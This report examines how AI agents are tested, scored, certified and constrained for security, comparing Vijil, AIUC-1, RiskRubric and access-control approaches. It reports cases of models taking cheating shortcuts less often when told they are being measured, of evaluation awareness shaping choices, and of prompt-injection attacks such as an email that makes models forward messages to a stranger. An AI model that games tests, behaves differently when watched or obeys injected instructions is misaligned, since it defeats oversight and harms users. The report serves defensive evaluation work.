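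Dziemian and colleagues caution that their rates are an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not the frequency of attacks in real life. Contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas a real attacker would have to find that out. Gray Swan, which ran the contest, also sells red teaming. Still, researchers from several AI companies and the British and American governments took part in the study, and the contestants' attempts are better evidence of the threat than a vendor's description of it.

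Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, studied a ten-day contest with 217 active players. About 98 percent completed the introductory task, but only about 34 percent solved the final one, and defences with several steps caused the worst bottlenecks. Defences therefore help, which supports running guardrails alongside tests, but they don't guarantee protection, since about a third of the players got past the final one.

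### When repetition stops helping

Running more tests is not always worth the money. In *Guarding the Age of Agents*, a talk on agent security, Bo Li (2025) described a system with about 15 automated attack algorithms. Adding more did not dramatically raise the attacks' success rate, apparently because the existing ones already covered different kinds of attack.

Li's finding limits what Sharma can claim but doesn't refute him, because Li was talking about adding methods to a test, not repeating the test after an agent has changed. More tests of an unchanged agent give a tighter estimate of its failure rate but may reveal few new kinds of failure. Repetition is most useful when there is something new to test, such as a different model, an extra tool, a revised policy or a new attack. Dziemian and colleagues reached a similar view of security benchmarks, which they say go out of date quickly,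 and they plan further contests with new scenarios and newer models.

### Agents that notice the test

More frequent testing also helps less if an agent behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute found that in 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

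A model that suspects it is being tested may not act any differently, but there is some evidence that it can. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when peralice added a line stating that the environment measured agent behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

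Anthropic has studied the question on a larger scale. It found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models, as cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

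In Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, an interview from June 2026, Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that models which spot an artificial set-up often decide it is only a simulation and go ahead with the harmful action. A test can therefore make an agent look worse than it is, as well as better, and a buyer who doesn't know which has happened cannot correct the score.

This problem is a further reason to watch agents in real use, as Sharma argues, rather than simply run Diamond more often. But telemetry has gaps too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from the AI Security Institute's testing that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening. Simpler failures can also go unnoticed. If the refund agent wrongly refuses a customer who then gives up, the record looks like any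 other refusal.

### Finding failures sooner and causing fewer of them

Suppose the refund agent handles 5,000 claims a week and a new fault makes it wrongly pay 0.1 percent of them, at $200 each. The shop loses $1,000 a week. Finding and fixing the fault after one week limits the total loss to $1,000, compared with $13,000 if the shop waits for a quarterly audit. Continuous testing can reduce harm even if new faults appear as often as before, provided somebody repairs the agent or switches it off. It helps much less with a hospital agent whose first serious mistake is irreversible.

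In 2024 Sharma called fixing problems "the much harder problem" and said that almost every paper in the field was about attacks. Fredrikson made a similar point two years later. He said that a programmer who finds a classic memory bug in ordinary software knows how to remove it, but AI security has not reached that stage.

A fix can also cause new mistakes. A developer might stop the split-claim fraud by telling the agent to refuse any second claim from the same customer, but the agent would then turn away someone who received two broken lamps. To catch such mistakes, the developer has to rerun the old tests after every change, including the ones with honest customers. When Darwin proposes the fixes and Diamond grades the result, the agent may also get better at Diamond's tests without getting better at its job, so a careful buyer would hold back some tests that the developers and Vijil's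 modules have never used.

Vijil said in its March announcement that customers typically measure improvements within weeks, but it did not say how many agents were involved, how large the improvements were, or whether they were in test scores or in real incidents. Tambwekar's abstract has no such data either. A convincing study would compare similar agents, some tested only before launch and others tested continuously, and have an outsider count the harmful failures and wrongly refused requests per thousand tasks. The SmartRecruiters result that Vijil publicizes measures how quickly agents ship, not how often they fail afterwards.

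## Who should vouch for an agent, and what other security experts propose

In a SecurityBrief article on Darwin, Sharma said developers of agents for critical work "must prove to business owners" that the agents behave as expected. On Tech Talks Daily, he said a company's head of security should expect a complete risk assessment, while the business owner should get proof that the agent will serve the organisation's interests. A developer could meet both demands with its own tests or Vijil's, since he did not ask for a certificate from an outside body.

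SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Vijil's software generates documents for the EU's AI Act and for the AI risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency. These documents help a customer argue that its agents can be trusted, but the customer is still vouching for itself.

### Trust in the scorer

Sharma argues that customers can trust Vijil's score because they can inspect the tests and results. According to Mayfield, he added that Vijil did not need to keep its evaluation methods secret, because he saw the company's future in fixing the problems the tests find.

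Vijil's openness is very useful. Hans found the fault in his agent because he could read the individual failures. But customers can't see what Vijil never thought to test, and Vijil is open only with its customers. If a software company hires Vijil to test its refund agent and then shows a shop a score of 95, the shop has to rely on the software company for the details.

Sharma's plan to sell the fixes creates a conflict of interest. A low first score helps Vijil sell Dome and Darwin, and a high second score suggests that they worked. This doesn't show that Vijil has distorted a score. A customer who reads the results would probably notice crude cheating, but would have a harder time noticing if Vijil mostly tested for problems it knows how to fix.

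SiliconANGLE also reported that the trust score reflects "the level of defenses that have been implemented" as well as test results. If so, installing a guardrail could raise an agent's score before anyone knows whether the guardrail stops attacks. A careful buyer would ask for the test results separately and pay a different firm to run the second round of tests.

### AIUC-1 and the insurance behind it

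The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a startup that wants insurance to reward companies for making agents safer. Its founders include an early Anthropic employee and a former chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Fortune (2025) described its standard, AIUC-1, as combining existing frameworks with new safeguards for agents that an auditor can check. AIUC-1 is modeled on SOC 2, an audit report on a company's security controls that business customers often request from software suppliers.

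In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser counts more than 50 controls, covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), a guide from Schellman, the first accredited auditor, puts the whole certification process at four to eight weeks. AIUC first looks for gaps and helps the company close them. It then tests the agent for problems such as prompt injection, leaked data and unsafe use of tools, and an auditor reviews the evidence. BSI, the British standards organisation, now also audits companies' policies and processes for the scheme.

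AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, gives the example of an agent attempting an unauthorised refund. The business would provide the agent's transaction limits, the records of its tool calls and the settings that restrict it to approved tools. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. An auditor can look in the payment system to see whether the refund ceiling exists, which the tests Vijil listed in 2024 did not cover.

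Insurtech Insights reports more than 5,000 simulated attacks. Mindgard, which sells such testing, cautions in its guide *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) that the total includes many variations on the same attacks. Passing all of them is therefore weaker evidence than passing 5,000 independent tests.

AIUC also has a larger conflict of interest than Vijil. Zeltser points out that it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies it certifies. A company seeking a certificate chooses its auditor, and it has a lot of freedom over what the auditor examines because AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings.

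AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused insured losses. That is a real incentive, but it looks weaker given Mindgard's account of the insurance, in which a licensed insurer pays the claims and AIUC earns commission, possibly with a bonus when claims are low. Suppose the insurer collects a $100,000 premium, gives AIUC $20,000 of it and later pays a $1 million claim. The insurer loses $920,000, while AIUC keeps its $20,000 and loses any bonus and perhaps the insurer's goodwill.

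AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that compulsory liability insurance would produce better assessments of AI developers, because insurers would risk their own money. By that reasoning, a buyer should give most weight to the judgement of the insurer that pays the claims, and should ask whether that insurer examined the agent or relied on AIUC's certificate. The voice-software company ElevenLabs obtained the first policy linked to AIUC-1. An insurer's willingness to cover its agents is stronger evidence than a good score from a firm with no money at stake, though how much stronger depends on the policy's limits and exclusions.

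### RiskRubric's grades

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, takes a cheaper approach with RiskRubric, a public report card. Sima (2025), in *Announcing RiskRubric.ai*, described grades from A to F for more than 40 models, with separate grades for transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. Testing used over 1,000 reliability prompts and over 200 hostile ones per model. Sima promised monthly updates, but the Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Overview* (2025) lists daily updates.

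A test of 200 hostile prompts can expose a weak model, but it is too small to establish that a model can be trusted. By the arithmetic used earlier for 1,000 clean tests, a model that resisted all 200 could still fail up to about 1.5 percent of the time.

A model's grade also doesn't cover the agent that someone builds with it. Two shops could use the same model, but one might limit its agent to $100 refunds while the other gives its agent unrestricted access to the company's bank account. The Cloud Security Alliance has moved to address this with its *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026), released in June, which covers agents and MCP servers, the programs that connect models to outside tools and data.

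Catteddu (2026), in *RiskRubric Updates*, names Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk as the independent partners behind the new version's tests. Buyers can compare the results of the different testers. But according to Tarre (2026), in *Tumeryk joins Cloud Security Alliance on AI risk scoring*, Tumeryk's chief executive co-wrote the new version's concept paper, so one of the scorers helped to design the scoring. Vijil, AIUC and RiskRubric all depend on people with something to sell, probably because few others know how to do this work.

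### Certificates for agents that keep changing

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, with new technical tests every quarter. If the shop accepts one fix from Darwin each week, the certificate will cover about 52 versions of its refund agent, and AIUC will have tested only a handful of them. Mindgard adds that AIUC has published no procedure for when an agent fails a quarterly test.

AIUC recognises the problem. Its submission lists changes that should lead a financial institution to reassess an agent, including a new model version, revised instructions, extra tools, wider permissions, a different country and new threats. AIUC generally prefers retesting only what the change affects, provided the institution can show that the rest is unaffected. That is hard to show for an agent whose behaviour depends on all of its instructions at once. AIUC gives this advice to financial institutions but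 doesn't present it as a condition of its own certificate.

The safest reading of a certificate is that a particular version of the agent met the standard on a particular date. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. A company could still use Sharma's continuous testing by running Vijil between AIUC's visits and letting the outside testers repeat a sample of Vijil's tests. AIUC itself writes that certification should "inform, and never substitute for" an institution's own judgement.

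### Testing behaviour or limiting access

Some security experts would start with what an agent can reach, rather than how well it behaves. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for a dangerous combination of three powers. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, explains on Latent Space that an agent is at risk when it reads material from untrusted sources, has access to private information and can send that information elsewhere. A shop's refund agent that reads complaints, looks up customers' addresses and writes emails has all three powers. The shop could remove the last by letting the agent send only fixed messages to the address on the order.

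The great advantage of this approach is that developers don't have to anticipate the attack. If the agent has no way to send the data out, even a clever new prompt can't make it do so. Limiting financial losses works the same way. If five of 5,000 hostile attempts succeed and each costs the shop $5,000, it loses $25,000. A firm limit of $100 per success reduces the loss to $500. To get the same result by improving the agent's behaviour, developers would have to cut the success rate to one in 50,000, and they would need about 150,000 tests without a successful attack to show with 95 percent confidence that they had done so.

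Geoffrey Mattson, chief executive of SecureAuth, makes a similar case for controlling identity and permissions. According to the host's summary on the podcast Tech Talks Daily, Mattson urges businesses to look much more closely at what agents are allowed to do, because an attacker who manipulates an agent gains whatever access it has. SecureAuth sells identity and access software, so his advice also suits his business.

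Intellyx presents this as a rival to Vijil's approach, saying many companies believe they should govern agents through permissions, as they do employees, instead of measuring their behaviour. Sharma supports both. He recommends least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task requires), access that expires, containment, and smaller models for narrow, high-risk jobs. By default, he would prohibit whatever the policy doesn't expressly allow, which is at least as strict as anything in the summary of Mattson's views.

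They therefore differ mostly in emphasis, but the difference could affect which project a company pays for first. Access controls do little about harm that an agent causes within its permissions. A hiring agent has to read CVs and rank candidates, and if it ranks them unfairly, no permission setting will reveal it. A company using such an agent needs behavioural tests first. A company whose coding agent can delete the customer database should restrict the agent's access before buying any tests.

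Setting permissions is also harder than it sounds. Gray Swan's founders say that agents commonly run with all the permissions of the person using them, and that many organisations struggle to manage access even for their human staff. If an agent has to ask for consent whenever it gets stuck, people may get used to clicking yes.

### Records that outsiders can check

Even good tests and tight permissions may not settle a dispute about what an agent did. Najwa Aaraj wants companies to be able to prove what their agents did. In *Technology Innovation Institute: AI agents need proof, not promises* (2026), she describes a finance agent that updates supplier records and makes payments. Company policy may require the agent to use approved tools and get a person's permission for certain decisions, but the policy doesn't prove that the agent did either. Ordinary logs may be incomplete, and an outsider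 may have no way to check them.

Aaraj's solution combines several techniques. Confidential computing protects data during processing. Hardware-based attestation lets an outsider confirm that the approved software ran in the approved environment. Cryptographic records make later tampering easier to detect, and an identity system establishes which agent acted. Aaraj runs the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi research centre that works on cryptography and secure systems, so she too recommends technology in her employer's field.

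Renee Davis reaches a similar conclusion in *Agents expose the limitations of trust* (2026), a guest column for SiliconANGLE. An agent might collect information from several systems, pass it to a second agent and authorise a payment. Even if each system is secure, nobody may have a complete record of how the payment came about. Davis wants companies to ask what evidence a system produces and whether anyone can verify it without trusting the vendor. A trust score that only Vijil can reproduce would not meet that standard.

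The shop can use a failure rate of one in 1,000 to estimate next month's losses, but an auditor needs these records to find out who approved a particular $5,000 refund. Even a perfect record, however, may prove only that the approved agent followed the approved procedure and made a bad decision. In a hospital, the record helps the investigation, but it doesn't help the patient unless the system also blocks actions that lack the required approval.

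Such a record also may not explain the decision. AIUC warns against treating a model's written reasoning as an authoritative account of how it acted, because the model may not have followed the steps it displays. It prefers to keep records of inputs, tool calls, permissions and human approvals. A bank could then prove what information its agent had, but perhaps not why the agent refused a loan.

Sharma agrees with part of this. He recommends trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can support attestation, and Vijil collects telemetry. But Vijil uses telemetry mainly to improve the agent, whereas Aaraj and Davis want evidence that will convince an outsider, perhaps years later. A company that follows their advice has to buy different infrastructure and keep the records. The expense is hard to justify for $40 refunds but much easier to justify for large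 payments, where one disputed transaction could cost more than the whole system.

### Whether to trust the agent at all

Schneier focuses on the data an agent uses. In *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (2025), he argues that security engineers are good at keeping data available and are making progress on confidentiality, but have never properly solved integrity. He uses "integrity" to mean that data are accurate and complete, and that someone can correct them when they are wrong.

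An agent can pass every test of integrity in Sharma's sense, which is resistance to attack, and still fail for lack of integrity in Schneier's sense. For example, if a fraudster alters a delivery record so that a parcel appears lost, the refund agent will follow its policy correctly and pay him, and more tests of the agent won't correct the record.

Schneier, writing about personal assistants, proposes storing people's data separately from the AI systems that use it. Each person would control access to their data, see who had used it and correct mistakes. Engineers could then improve data security without waiting for better AI. He discloses that he works on such a system at Inrupt. A business could borrow the idea by letting its refund agent read delivery records but not change them. It would still need to test the agent, because the agent could make bad decisions from accurate records.

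Kolter and Fredrikson focus on the model, which they treat as untrusted. Fredrikson doesn't think people are reliably harder to fool than AI models. In a Gray Swan contest that compared people with AI agents operating a web browser, skilled attackers deceived the people 60 to 70 percent of the time, while a couple of the models fell for only a handful of attacks. But he stresses that models and people fall for different things. For example, some leading models will still obey an email telling them they are in a simulation and should forward all future messages to a stranger.

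Their company therefore sells Cygnal, a separate model that checks what goes into an agent and what the agent is about to do. They see no need to stop a coding agent that reads a malicious instruction but ignores it, but they would step in when its next action breaks company policy. They also call for isolation, authentication and access controls, and admit that Cygnal cannot yet secure everything an agent like OpenClaw might do.

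Gray Swan, like Vijil, sells both the tests and the protection, and much of the practical advice is the same. But to enforce high-risk policies, Sharma would turn them into fixed rules, while Kolter thinks many company policies are too vague for that and need a trained model to interpret them. Cygnal might therefore help decide which complaints are fair, but it is also a model, and an attacker may be able to fool it.

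The larger difference is over what should happen after an agent does well. Intellyx describes Vijil's dashboard as tracking agents from discovery through testing to acceptance as safe and predictable. A manager could reasonably conclude that a refund agent with an excellent record has earned a limit of $1,000 instead of $100. A second manager, who regards the model as permanently untrusted, would raise the limit only if the shop could afford the worst result, however good the record. The two managers might choose the same limit for low-value refunds, but they could disagree by millions of dollars for a payments agent.

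Kolter's best argument for the stricter view is that so many agents run on the same few models. Suppose a company has forty agents, each with a 1 percent chance of a serious breach this year. It should expect 0.4 breaches on average. If the risks are independent, the agents will almost certainly not all fail together. If all the risk comes from one flaw in a shared model, there is a 1 percent chance that an attacker breaches all forty. The forty trust scores could be identical in both cases, so the company would have to test for shared weaknesses and limit the total damage its agents could do at once.
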